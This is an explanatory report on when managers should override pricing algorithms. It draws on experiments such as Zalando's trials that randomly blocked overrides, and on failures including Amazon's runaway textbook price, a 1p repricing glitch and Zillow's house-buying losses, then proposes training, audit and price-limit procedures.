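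The employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model, and interviews suggested that this reassured them. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the simple model being easier to question. Both studies dealt with quantities, and managers may second-guess prices even more, since they see prices every day as customers.

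Telling people what data an algorithm uses has worked better than explaining its calculations. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports three online experiments on predicting demand, again without prices. The first, with 20 products, confirmed that people tend to give the algorithm the same weight every time, which raised their prediction errors by 20 to 61 per cent. In the second, participants learned which data the algorithm used, but not how it used them, and their errors fell by 25 per cent. The third encouraged people to depart from the algorithm only because of information it lacked, which reduced errors by 34 per cent.

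Managers also need to know when a case, such as pricing umbrellas during a week of floods, is unlike the data that trained the algorithm. The prediction experiments in *Warnings and Endorsements* found that people didn't vary their adjustments to an algorithm's output enough between ordinary and unusual cases. Participants who faced a mixture of both ended up 143 to 176 per cent further from the best prediction than those who faced only one kind. Warnings on unusual cases reduced this distance by 35 per cent on average, endorsements on ordinary cases by 28 per cent, and both together by 49 per cent. A pricing screen could show the same labels, though the experiments didn't involve prices.

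Recent research on pricing itself gives little reason to rely on explanations alone. In *Thinking About The Consequences*, Hendriks, Holstein and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that users often override recommendations even when these are explained. The researchers worked with the provider of a hotel pricing system to find out why. Some of those overrides may be justified.

### How well the evidence supports the advice of Spann and colleagues

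Spann and colleagues advise firms whose managers resist pricing algorithms to explain how the algorithm works, build managers' insights into it, and involve managers in overseeing it. They did not test this advice.

The evidence on explanations comes mostly from forecasting and stock decisions, and it supports a narrower version of the advice. Managers benefit from learning what the data contain and when the model is working in unfamiliar conditions. Explaining the calculations may raise their confidence more than their competence. Spann and colleagues hope that explainable AI (methods for showing why a model gave a particular output) will make algorithms less opaque. The results at Tapestry suggest that a firm should test such tools on its own managers before relying on them.

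A field experiment supports building managers' knowledge into the algorithm. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports an experiment with a company that chose drinks for vending machines. Workers were generally reluctant to follow the algorithm's advice, but became more willing once it took account of their own forecasts. This finding is about acceptance of advice, and it comes from product selection rather than pricing.

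How a firm asks for this knowledge also matters. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for a complete forecast with asking only how much to adjust for information the algorithm lacks. Suppose the umbrella manager knows that the rival's closure should add about 30 sales to the usual 40. Asked for a complete forecast, the manager might say 62 one day and 75 the next, because reweighing the old sales data adds random error. Asking only for the adjustment avoids that error. Adjustments worked better in both a mathematical proof and experiments with students and online workers. The advantage disappears for perfectly consistent forecasters and shrinks when people judge the private information itself inconsistently.

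In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer used an aluminium retailer's sales records to model how each salesperson set prices. In a field experiment, salespeople then saw their own model's price and could revise their quotes. Such a model learns a person's habits as well as their expertise, so if the pharmacy chain had copied its less experienced managers, it would have automated their overpricing. Spann and colleagues also warn against introducing human bias, and think managers' insights are most useful where past data are scarce.

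Spann and colleagues call involvement in oversight perhaps the most important part. The evidence for it is more about whether people accept the algorithm than whether they detect its errors. Colleagues' involvement seems to have encouraged employees at Tapestry to follow the machine-learning model. In Normann and colleagues' pricing game, the right to override increased adoption of the software, but participants then followed its recommendation to charge the high price of 4 in only 50 to 79 per cent of cases. Spann and colleagues also want managers to ask customers how they feel about the algorithm's prices. This could reveal problems that don't show up in sales data, but asking customers is a different skill from spotting a wrong price and needs its own training.

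### A training plan

The plan below is a proposal. Experiments, mostly with people who were not pricing managers, support parts of it. The planted errors and the final test are based on reasoning rather than a trial.

1. **Practise predicting sales.** Trainees look at a past week and predict how many units the firm sold at the price it charged, then see the true figure. To practise choosing prices, they need a simulated shop in which the trainer has set the demand curve, since old records show the result of only one price. They should price the same product repeatedly and see their sales each time, as in the second experiment by Liang and colleagues.

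2. **Learn what is missing from the data.** For each group of products, the firm lists what the algorithm's data include and leave out. Before changing a practice price, the trainee names the missing information and estimates its effect. The firm can add short rules about where the model does badly, such as "forecasts for umbrellas have been poor during festivals". Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, propose a method for finding such areas in the data and describing them in plain language.

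3. **Find planted errors.** Trainers copy a real price list and put mistakes into it: a cost in the wrong currency, a rival's price for a smaller pack, a weather feed that stopped on Tuesday. Some mistakes should affect a whole group of products, so that trainees practise escalating them. The list also needs surprising prices that are correct, or trainees will learn to reject anything unusual. None of these prices should be able to reach a customer.

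4. **Review real overrides.** When managers override a price at work, they record the reason and the sales they expect. Each month they compare that forecast with what happened. A manager whose forecasts keep coming out too high has something to learn. A point of comparison helps, as Zara found when it showed managers last year's revenue score beside this year's.

5. **Test for missed errors and needless overrides.** A trainee who rejects every price will catch every planted error, and one who accepts every price will make no needless changes. The test has to count both.

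Suppose Ana and Ben each review 100 practice prices, 10 of them faulty. Each missed error costs the firm 500, and each needless override costs 20. The last row applies their error rates to ordinary work, where only 10 prices in 1,000 are faulty.

| Result | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty prices missed | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sound prices changed | 9 of 90 | 45 of 90 |
| Cost in the test | 1,180 | 900 |
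| Expected cost per 1,000 prices at work | 2,980 | 9,900 |

Ben does better in the test because it contains so many errors. At work, where errors are rare, changing half of the correct prices costs far more than missing a few wrong ones. The firm should therefore estimate how often real errors occur and weight the scores accordingly. It should also tell trainees that the practice list contains more errors than usual, so that they don't return to work expecting one price in ten to be wrong. With only ten planted errors, one lucky catch raises the score by ten percentage points, so the firm shouldn't pass or fail anyone on one test.

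The pharmacy results suggest training newer managers first. If the firm can't train them all at once, it can train them in random order and compare the prices set by trained managers with those set by managers still waiting. That comparison should run for well over two months, since the pharmacy managers hardly changed their prices in the first two months.

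## Telling useful overrides from harmful ones

Unlike the trainer in a training exercise, nobody at work knows which prices are wrong, so a firm has only its sales records to judge whether its managers' overrides help. A simple comparison of the products that managers repriced with those they left alone gives a misleading answer.

### Why the easy comparison misleads

Suppose a shop sells 100 styles of shoe, and its managers discount 20 of them below the algorithm's price because they are selling badly. Those 20 styles then earn 60 each per week. If they would have earned only 50 at the algorithm's price, each override gained 10 per week. Comparing them with the other 80 styles, which earn 100 each, would make each override appear to lose 40.

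The bias can also make managers' overrides look better than they are. If managers raise prices mainly on shoes that a film star has just worn, the shoes will sell well after the override, but they would have sold well at the old price too. Comparing the same shoes before and after an override is no more reliable. A bad week is partly bad luck, so a style that sold poorly last week will tend to recover anyway, and the recovery will look like an effect of the override.

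To judge whether an override helped, an analyst has to estimate what the product would have earned at the algorithm's price. The analyst can adjust for season, stock and past sales, but cannot account for the information outside the data that managers often act on.

A firm can test overrides by letting managers propose them as usual and then blocking some at random. Managers wanted to reprice all of these products, so the blocked and unblocked groups differ, on average, only in whether the new price took effect. The difference in their profits estimates the average effect of an override, but it doesn't show whether a particular override was right.

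Zalando, the online fashion retailer, has done this twice. Huelden and colleagues believe they were the first to run a fully randomised experiment on people and pricing algorithms inside a working business.

### Who changes prices at Zalando

Each week, Zalando's software forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 levels of discount. The algorithm then sets a discount between 0 and 70 per cent to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Rules limit how much a price can change in a week and how large the discount can be.

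Category managers at Zalando each look after one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear. They see the algorithm's prices and can propose only lower ones, usually once a week. They follow fashion closely and may notice a trend before it shows in the sales data. They may also want to clear a style that Zalando has bought too much of. Some told the researchers that they also step in because they can't see how the algorithm reaches its prices and don't trust it.

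Pricing managers then approve or reject the proposals for each country. They check whether the overall level of discount suits the country's business targets, and they decide on batches that can contain thousands of products rather than examining each product. A category manager's discount is the same in every country where Zalando sells the product, because a category contains about 39,000 products on average and setting separate prices for each country would take too long. As a result, nobody checks whether a given discount is better than the algorithm's price in a given country.

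Overrides accounted for about 7 per cent of daily prices, 15 per cent of revenue and 7 per cent of profit. A euro of revenue from repriced products therefore brought in less than half as much profit as a euro from other products. This is the same comparison as in the shoe shop, and it can't show whether the discounts were mistakes.

### Predicting which overrides will do harm

Zalando didn't want to risk blocking good overrides in its first trial, so it needed a way to pick out the doubtful ones. It used the predicted margin difference, which is the difference between the profit margins the software predicts at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. The company already used a similar measure to judge pricing, but had never applied it to people's decisions.

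Huelden and colleagues give no formula, so this example compares predicted profits. A coat costs Zalando 30 and sold for 100 last week in two countries. A category manager wants to charge 60 in both.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's price | 90 | 80 |
| Predicted profit at the algorithm's price | 10 coats × 60 = 600 | 4 coats × 50 = 200 |
| Predicted profit at the manager's price of 60 | 16 coats × 30 = 480 | 8 coats × 30 = 240 |
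| Predicted difference | −120 | +40 |

The discount is too generous for country A, where the coat sells reasonably well at 90. In country B, the manager's price of 60 is better according to the software's own forecast. A guardrail could explain why the algorithm didn't choose 60 there itself. If it can't cut a price by more than 20 in a week, 80 was the lowest it could go, whereas the manager has no such limit.

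Huelden and colleagues believe some overrides do well because a manager who knows the product can safely go beyond the guardrails that protect Zalando from bad forecasts. They didn't test this explanation, and it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from the manager's knowledge. If the software would have chosen 60 without the guardrail, Zalando might get the same result by loosening it.

The measure has the same weakness as the tool PepsiCo's planners use to test overrides, because both rely on the forecast that the manager is disputing. Only a trial can show whether the measure ranks overrides well enough to be useful.

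### Blocking the overrides with the worst predictions

Zalando's first trial used the half of proposed overrides that ranked lowest on this measure, in 12 countries that the pricing managers had selected. These overrides covered 32,897 products, or 124,923 combinations of product and country. If a shop blocks the discount on black boots but allows it on similar brown ones, customers may switch between them and distort the comparison. The researchers therefore sorted the products into 5,593 groups, designed so that customers would rarely switch between groups, and blocked or allowed overrides for a whole group at a time. The trial lasted 15 days. Category managers didn't know about it, so they couldn't change their proposals in response.

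Blocking these overrides raised prices by about 30 per cent. Sales fell by 65 per cent and revenue by 60 per cent, but profit rose by 237 per cent.

The researchers calculated that last figure by dividing the change in profit by the size of the profit or loss that the products would have made with the overrides in place. When they split the sample in two by predicted quality, one half would have made a profit and the other a loss. Their published ratios imply that this profit or loss was about eight times as large in the lower-ranked half as in the other. If the lower-ranked half made the loss, which seems likely, the whole sample also made a loss, and blocking turned every €100 of loss into €137 of profit. If the lower-ranked half made the profit, blocking turned every €100 of profit into €337. Huelden and colleagues don't publish amounts in euros, so the percentage gives little idea of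 how much money Zalando gained.

The ranking worked even among these low-ranked overrides, as the gain from blocking was 58 per cent smaller in the better-ranked half than in the worse-ranked half. Prices varied more between countries once Zalando stopped applying the managers' uniform discounts. This fits the idea that the discounts suited some countries and not others, though it doesn't prove that uniformity caused the lost profit.

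### Blocking every override

The second trial covered the whole range of about 650,000 products in eight countries, or roughly five million combinations of product and country. For 13 days, Zalando blocked every override in the treated groups, however promising it looked. The table compares the results with those of the earlier trial. The results shown for the second trial cover only products with an override that pricing managers had approved.

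| Overrides that Zalando blocked | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial: worst-ranked half | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second trial: all | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second trial: worse-ranked half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second trial: better-ranked half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

Revenue and profit each fell by about 4 per cent across all products, the great majority of which had no override, but these falls could have been due to chance.

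Blocking overrides reduced profit on the affected products by an estimated 13 per cent, but the result wasn't statistically significant. Given the published standard error, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 29 per cent loss to a 4 per cent gain, so the overrides may still have made a difference. A cruder comparison, using only the days of the trial, put the loss at 30 per cent. However, the products in the blocked group were about 22 per cent less profitable even before the trial, probably by chance, and the 13 per cent estimate corrects for that.

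The average also hides two opposite results. Blocking the better-ranked overrides cut profit by 32 per cent, with a plausible range of 11 to 54 per cent, so those overrides had been making Zalando money. Blocking the worse-ranked ones seems to have raised profit a little, although the plausible range runs from a 9 per cent loss to a 30 per cent gain. A firm that looked only at the average might have concluded that overrides hardly matter and abolished them all, including the profitable ones.

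The worse-ranked half of overrides in the second trial was meant to match those in the first, but blocking it raised profit by only 11 per cent, compared with 237 per cent in the first. The 11 per cent rise was not statistically significant, which Huelden and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of observations. The smaller sample can't explain the whole gap between the trials, because even the top of the plausible range for the second is 30 per cent. The discounts in the second trial were also only about half as deep, the countries were different, and percentage changes from a baseline near zero can vary widely. Another retailer could reasonably expect such a ranking to separate better overrides from worse ones, but not to triple its profit on them.

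### What happens to the stock that doesn't sell

Both trials ended after about two weeks. By then, the products with blocked overrides had sold far fewer units, leaving more unsold clothes in the warehouse. Whether blocking was a good idea depends on what Zalando eventually got for those clothes, but Huelden and colleagues neither define profit nor say how they value unsold stock.

Suppose a shop has 100 jackets that it bought for 40 each. With a manager's discount, it charges 42 and sells 30 in two weeks, for a profit of 60. With the discount blocked, it charges 56 and sells 10, for a profit of 160. Blocking the discount cuts sales by two thirds and raises profit by 167 per cent, much like the pattern in the first trial, but it also leaves the shop with 20 more unsold jackets.

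| What the 20 extra jackets fetch later | Total profit with the discount blocked | Total profit with the discount |
|---|---|---|
| 45 each | 160 + 100 = 260 | 60 |
| 35 each | 160 − 100 = 60 | 60 |
| 30 each | 160 − 200 = −40 | 60 |

If the extra jackets later sell for less than 35 each, the manager was right to discount them, even though the trial seemed to show the opposite. This is plausible, because clearing surplus stock is one of the main reasons category managers give for their discounts. It matters most for the finding that blocking overrides raises profit. The finding that the better overrides are worth keeping is safer, because allowing them raised profit during the trial and also left less stock behind.

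Over a longer period, the revenue target could also reduce the gain from blocking. If Zalando loses revenue on the blocked products, the algorithm may have to discount others to reach the target. Prices across the whole range fell very slightly in the second trial, and Huelden and colleagues think the algorithm was making up for the higher prices on blocked products.

Three of the four researchers work at Zalando, and outsiders can't check the underlying data. But the experiment required the company's cooperation, and the results don't obviously favour either the software or the managers. Neither trial tested the pricing managers' approvals, so it isn't clear whether approving overrides in batches removes any bad ones.

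### A metals retailer that copied its salespeople

Zalando's measure applies to prices that managers have already proposed. A firm could instead decide in advance which prices need a person. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer explored this with their models of individual salespeople at an American aluminium and steel retailer. The company cuts metal to order for industrial customers, and its salespeople in Pennsylvania, New York and California set a price for each request.

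For each model, the researchers used the salesperson's past quotes to estimate how that person's profit margin depended on metal cost, order size, the customer's identity and other recorded facts. This method, which psychologists call judgmental bootstrapping, predicts what the salesperson would charge without using data on whether customers accepted.

A model that copies a manager's pricing can outperform the manager because it is consistent. In the umbrella shop, the best price is 30, which earns a weekly profit of 800. A manager who charges 25 in some weeks and 35 in others, for no good reason, earns 750 every week. A model that learns the manager's average price would charge 30 and earn 800.

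Columbia Business School's *Robots vs. Humans* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned more than 2,000 quotes over eight working days, covering over 4,000 separate products, or lines. For half of the quotes, salespeople saw the model's recommendation after entering their own price.

Quotes with a recommendation earned $10.95 more profit per line, a gain of 11 per cent. That came to more than $26,000 in eight days, which the researchers extrapolate to over $1.4 million a year. The recommendations worked by pulling salespeople's prices towards the model's. The same salespeople also handled quotes without a recommendation and may have applied what they learned to those, in which case the true gain would be larger. Eight days is too short to know whether salespeople would keep paying attention to the recommendations, or whether regular customers would react to the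 new prices.

The researchers then estimated how likely customers were to accept different prices and simulated two other arrangements. In the first, the models priced every quote, which would have raised profit by 4.9 per cent compared with the salespeople's prices. In the second, another algorithm used details of the order and the customer to predict whether the salesperson or the model would earn more on each quote, then assigned the quote accordingly. This would have raised profit by 7.8 per cent. The algorithm assigned salespeople the more complicated orders, such as those with many items or metal that needed processing. Columbia Business School adds that orders from new customers also benefit from a person's involvement.

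The 4.9 and 7.8 per cent figures come from the working paper. The abstract of the version that Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer later published in *Marketing Science* repeats the 11 per cent and reports that dividing the quotes beat both alternatives, but doesn't give the margin. The three figures can't be used to rank the options, because the 11 per cent comes from real customers in a randomised trial and the others come from a demand model. As with the optimised car-loan rates, the same model guided the choice and estimated the profit, so the estimate could be too high. The company would have to test both approaches at the same time to find out whether dividing the quotes beats showing salespeople a recommendation.

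### Signs of a useful override

The metals retailer's results suggest that people add the most value when a case is unusual. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* reaches a related conclusion mathematically. In its model, a manager uses a rule of thumb to cap the price, and the firm charges the lower of the algorithm's price and the cap. For example, a petrol station's software might recommend $5.10 a gallon, but the manager caps the price at $5.00 because the station around the corner charges $4.80.

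If the algorithm keeps getting closer to the best price as data accumulate, and the manager's rule doesn't improve, the cap usually ends up adding nothing. The paper identifies three situations in which it can still help, even with plenty of data:

- The algorithm doesn't fully account for competitors' prices, so a simple rule such as matching a nearby rival supplies something it lacks.
- The algorithm assumes the wrong shape of demand, for example a straight line when the true relationship is curved. A manager who just remembers which past price earned the most makes no such assumption.
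- Errors have crept into the data. A manager's rule of thumb barely responds to a few bad records, while an algorithm may follow them.

A firm can look for these conditions in the reasons managers record. "The rival has cut its price and our data feed doesn't include it" describes a case where, according to the theory, an override should help, while "The price looks high" is too vague to identify one.

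The size of an override may also help show whether it is useful. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer cite a 2005 study by Nikolopoulos and colleagues, which found that large adjustments to statistical sales forecasts improved them while small ones did not. A manager who changes a price by 25 per cent probably has relevant information, while a 2 per cent change may just be tinkering. But Zalando's deep discounts show that large overrides can be expensive mistakes, so size is a poor test on its own.

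Inconsistent output is another sign that an override may help. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment by Wang and colleagues in which people and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. People added much more value when they overrode the algorithm because they had noticed inconsistencies in its output. A pricing manager could likewise override software that recommends a higher price for a plain jacket than for the lined version.

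The effect of an override may also depend on what the manager changes. In experiments with car-parts retailers, overriding the software's decisions cut profit by 5.77 per cent (*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*), while changing the forecasts fed into an inventory algorithm raised profit by 4.92 per cent (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*).

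### How overrides change what the algorithm learns

Overrides affect later prices as well as current profit because they change the data an algorithm learns from. According to CRA, the consultancy to which Cohen belongs, *Human-in-the-Loop Dynamic Pricing* by Chen, Cohen, Miao and Wang finds that managers and an algorithm together can outperform either alone, but only if the managers' judgment is different enough to improve the algorithm's learning and not so biased that it cancels out the algorithm's value. Early overrides are valuable because the algorithm learns from them, while later ones help mainly when they correct its errors.

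The umbrella shop shows why this could be so. Suppose the algorithm has only ever charged 30 and has sold about 40 umbrellas a week. Those sales are equally consistent with a demand of 100 − 2*p*, for which the best price is 30, and a demand of 70 − *p*, for which it is 40. More weeks at 30 can't show which is correct, because both formulas give sales of 40 at that price.

Now suppose a manager overrides the price to 35. The shop should sell 30 a week under the first demand line and 35 under the second. If chance moves weekly sales by about 5 in either direction, one week of sales won't show which line is right, but four weeks will give a fair indication. With an override to 31, expected sales would be 38 or 39, a gap one fifth as large, so it would take 25 times as long, or about 100 weeks, to learn as much. An override to 45 would reveal the difference quickly, but if demand is 100 − 2*p*,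 it would cost the shop 450 a week.

What the algorithm learns from an override is worth more when more weeks remain in which to use it. If demand is really 70 − *p*, moving from 30 to 40 raises weekly profit from 800 to 900. That adds up to 5,000 over 50 remaining weeks, but only 200 over two. Correcting a one-off error, such as failing to allow for a rival's closure, earns the same in any week. So once the algorithm has a good estimate of demand, overrides help mostly by correcting such errors.

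The same reasoning applies to Zalando, whose trials measured profit over two weeks and so could not include any benefit from what the algorithm learned later. A discount that lost money in the trial might still have produced useful data about demand at low prices.

*Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) represents a person's part in this kind of learning as a probability. A bandit is an algorithm that learns by trying options and observing the results. In a situation *x*, such as a rainy Tuesday in March, the person accepts the algorithm's price with probability *p*(*x*) and otherwise charges a different one. If *p*(*x*) is always 1, the firm has fully delegated pricing to the algorithm, and if it is always 0, the algorithm has no influence.

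It matters that the probability of an override depends on the situation. If the owner of a holiday flat accepts nearly every price on ordinary days but rejects most of them during festivals, the algorithm will get little data on what its festival prices would earn, and it may go on recommending poor ones for years. The software also has to store the price the owner charged. Suppose it recommends 100, the owner charges 120 and the flat stays empty. If the software recorded the price as 100, the algorithm would learn to recommend less, even though 100 might have filled the flat.

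Random blocking also helps with this problem, because it lets the algorithm's price take effect in some situations where managers would normally have replaced it. This provides the data the algorithm was missing.

### An override audit

A firm smaller than Zalando can use the same method if it has a fair number of overrides. The procedure below is based on the two trials, with changes to address their weaknesses.

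1. **Log each override before it takes effect.** Managers record the reason and their sales forecast, as in the training plan, along with both prices. A short list of reasons makes later comparison easier: new information, a suspected error, surplus stock, company policy, or a price that just looks wrong.

2. **Predict the margin difference.** The demand model estimates profit at both prices, including the likely value of whatever remains unsold. The firm then sorts the overrides into bands by predicted difference, before it knows any results.

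3. **Block a random share in every band.** Products that customers might swap for one another should go into the same group, so that the firm blocks or allows their overrides together. Managers should know that the firm will block some of their overrides, but not which ones. Obvious faults, such as a price with a missing digit, should be exempt, because a firm shouldn't knowingly charge a wrong price to complete an experiment.

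4. **Compare profits within each band.** The comparison should run until most of the affected stock has sold, or count what remains at a realistic clearance price. It should use money, since percentages mislead when the baseline is close to zero.

5. **Adjust the threshold.** The firm stops overrides in the bands where they lose money, allows them where they make money, and keeps testing where the answer is unclear.

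Suppose a retailer logs 1,200 overrides in a season, with 400 in each of three bands. It blocks 100 at random in each band and allows the other 300. Profit varies widely across products, with a standard deviation of 60.

| Predicted effect of the override | Average profit, override allowed | Average profit, override blocked | Measured effect | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of more than 20 | 70 | 95 | −25 | −39 to −11 |
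| Loss of 0 to 20 | 88 | 84 | +4 | −10 to +18 |
| Gain | 110 | 92 | +18 | +4 to +32 |

Some of the managers' overrides are valuable, even though the average override loses 1. Overrides in the top band gain 18 each, while those in the bottom band lose 25. Allowing all 1,200 would have lost the retailer 1,200 compared with having no overrides, but blocking only the bottom band would have gained it 8,800.

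In the middle band, the model predicted small losses, yet the overrides seem to have done no harm, perhaps because managers had information that the model lacked. Blocking every override with a predicted loss would have prevented the retailer from learning whether these were useful. The retailer should set the threshold at a predicted loss of 20 for now and test it by allowing overrides in the middle band for another season.

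The retailer should also keep allowing a random sample of overrides in the bottom band, perhaps one in ten. Managers may improve with training, or the demand model may get worse when fashions change, and a firm that blocks every override below the threshold would never find out. Once it has enough overrides, the retailer can also compare them by reason. If overrides for "new information" make money in every band and those for "looks wrong" lose money, the reason may be a better guide than the prediction to which overrides to allow.

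In the trial, blocking 100 good overrides in the top band lost about 1,800 in profit, though blocking 100 bad ones in the bottom band saved 2,500. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of 10 per product in one band, the retailer would need roughly 565 allowed overrides and 565 blocked ones. It would need more if it randomised whole groups of similar products, because products in the same group tend to do well or badly together.

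A small hotel that overrides 40 prices a month won't reach those numbers soon. It could pool its results with those of other hotels that use the same software, or learn from the delays before managers act on a new recommendation. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* uses these delays to estimate how guests respond to price. The old price stays in force because the manager is busy, not because demand has changed, so the delay is much like an accidental experiment. One version of the method, which compares changes in bookings directly, gave reliable estimates only when the researchers combined data from several hotels.

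## Setting limits, records and responsibilities inside the firm

An override audit takes weeks, but a faulty price can cost a seller thousands of pounds in an hour. A firm therefore also needs automatic limits and someone with the authority to stop the system. Some well-known pricing failures show which checks would have helped.

### A textbook for $23 million

In spring 2011, a member of Michael Eisen's biology lab went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*).

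According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), one of the two sellers of new copies charged 99.83 per cent of the other's price, while the other charged about 127 per cent of the first one's. Either rule could work alone, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent (0.9983 × 1.27 ≈ 1.27) every time both sellers updated. The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day, Eisen reports, one seller cut its price to $106.23 and the other's rule lowered its price to $134.97.

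Starting from $134.97, the price would take about 51 rounds to return to its peak under the same rules. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* notes that the sellers repriced only once a day, which slowed the spiral. At that pace they would have about seven weeks to notice the problem, compared with just over two days if they repriced hourly.

A ceiling of $500 would have stopped the rise in the sixth round. A limit on the size of each change would only have slowed it, since a price that rises by 10 per cent a week still goes from $135 to about $19,000 in a year. A seller that follows a rival's price needs at least one limit based on something else, such as the price of used copies.

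### An hour of penny prices

On 12 December 2014, between 7 and 8 pm, a fault in RepricerExpress, a program independent sellers used to keep their prices competitive, cut the prices of goods on Amazon's British site to as little as 1p. One seller, a video-games retailer, had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78 when it spoke to Channel 4 News (*Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch*, 2014). *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (Smith, 2014) puts the largest losses at up to $30,000, while Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a press report of up to £100,000.

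Amazon said it had cancelled the vast majority of the orders. But hundreds of orders Amazon dispatched for sellers were still going out, according to City A.M.'s *Amazon glitch sparks outrage as thousands of products sold for 1p*. Bold (2014) reported that the software company needed a few more hours to restore the old prices where it could.

A price floor just above cost would have blocked these sales if it still worked when the repricing software failed, but a floor stored inside that software may fail with it. EcommerceBytes quoted advice to choose software that double-checks prices against the seller's own range before sending them to Amazon. Running this check last, in a separate program, would be safer still. The same advice included having sellers ship their own orders, which gives them time to look at the prices first.

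The floor must also apply to the right amount. In *Possible Pricing Error*, an undated discussion among Amazon sellers, an anonymous seller reported selling £6 items for 67p, losing £2 to £3 on each of more than 300 sales. The seller blamed incorrect shipping charges in Amazon's data, which the seller's software had subtracted from its prices. A floor on price plus shipping could have allowed those sales, because the total may have looked normal.

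### Forecasts and managers' decisions at Zillow

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell. Its algorithm helped set the prices it paid, so Zillow lost money when those prices were too high. On 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business because house prices were much harder to forecast than it had expected. It wrote down its houses by about $304 million because it had bought homes that quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. Rich Barton, the chief executive, told investors that the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible", according to Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021).

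Forecast error was probably only part of Zillow's problem. BloombergQuint reported that property experts had originally vetted the algorithm's offers, but that Zillow cut back this work to make offers faster. The forecasts then fell behind a rapid rise in house prices in early 2021, so Zillow's offers were too low and it bought fewer homes than it wanted.

Shareholders who sued Zillow allege that managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7 per cent, using additions called overlays. Purchases more than doubled in one quarter. The shareholders also allege that Zillow cut contractors' pay and that this left it with a backlog of houses to renovate. *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) summarises these claims but does not decide whether they are true. Zillow attributed the extra purchases to better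 pricing models and strong demand. In October 2026 it agreed to settle the case for $212.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, subject to a judge's approval (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*).

An overlay of 7 per cent can correct a model whose forecasts are 7 per cent too low, but it becomes a danger if it stays in place after the market cools. Zillow had aimed to keep the business within two percentage points of breaking even, and an unnecessary overlay of 7 per cent would have been more than three times that tolerance.

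A firm can separate the model's error from the manager's if it records both the recommended price and the final price. Suppose a model recommends paying 300,000 for a house, a manager adds 7 per cent, and the firm buys it for 321,000. The firm later finds that it would have broken even at 295,000. Of the 26,000 loss, 5,000 comes from the model's recommendation and 21,000 from the manager's increase. If the firm had recorded only the final price, it might have blamed the model for the whole loss.

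Zillow could have spotted the problem before its losses were known by comparing the share of homes it was buying with its target. One employee said that it was buying 74 per cent of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, although executives wanted 50 to 60 per cent, according to Inman's *Zillow raced to catch up with Opendoor in a secret initiative* (2021). If a company makes 200 offers a week and expects owners to accept 60 per cent, chance alone will rarely push the rate above 67 per cent, so a higher rate suggests that the offers are too generous.

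The other figure is the number of unsold houses, which rose by over 6,600 in the third quarter, when Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). A cap on unsold houses would have slowed the buying even if everyone at Zillow had believed the forecasts. Zillow stopped making new purchases in October, but gave a shortage of renovation capacity as the reason.

### What limits cost

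Limits become more important as prices become easier to change. The gift shops that Spann and colleagues studied, in North American zoos, aquariums and museums, used to change prices only twice a year because printing new tags was laborious and expensive. That also kept anyone from mispricing a whole shop overnight, a protection that electronic labels removed. The researchers' estimates imply that when a shop raises the share of its product categories with electronic labels from 20 to 60 per cent, the chance of an item changing price in a given month rises by about 10 percentage points.

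The managers limited price levels, price changes and the price gaps between comparable products, and they set rules about price endings. The study doesn't measure how many errors these limits caught or how much profit the managers gave up by imposing them. Its data come from Evo, the consultancy that proposed the labels and employs one of the researchers.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the umbrella shop limits price changes to 10 per cent a week. When the rival closes and the best price jumps from 30 to 37.5, the shop can charge only 33. It earns 1,472 that week instead of 1,512.5, so the limit costs 40.5. In another week, a faulty data feed makes the algorithm recommend 60 when demand is normal. The shop would sell nothing at that price, but with the limit it charges 33 and earns 782. Preventing this one error therefore offsets the losses from about 19 weeks in which the limit blocks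 a justified price rise.

| Limit | Error it can catch | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum change | A sudden jump caused by bad data | The price adjusts slowly when demand really changes |
| Price floor | Penny prices | The shop can't clear stock that is now worth less than it cost |
| Price ceiling | A spiral like the textbook's | The shop loses profit when demand is unusually high |
| Gap between similar products | A large pack cheaper than a small one | An error in one product's price can spread to the others |
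| Number of changes per week | A rapid exchange of price cuts with a rival's software | A wrong price stays in place until the next permitted change |

Each limit therefore needs an exception. Managers should be able to correct an obvious error at any time, even if the correction exceeds the limits on the size or number of price changes. They should also be able to approve a clearance price below the floor.

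The firm should also count how often each limit changes a price. A ceiling that changes one price in 200 is probably catching unusual cases, but one that changes half is in effect setting prices. The firm could test a limit by adapting Zalando's method of blocking overrides at random. It would loosen the limit for a random selection of products and compare their profits with those of products still under the original limit.

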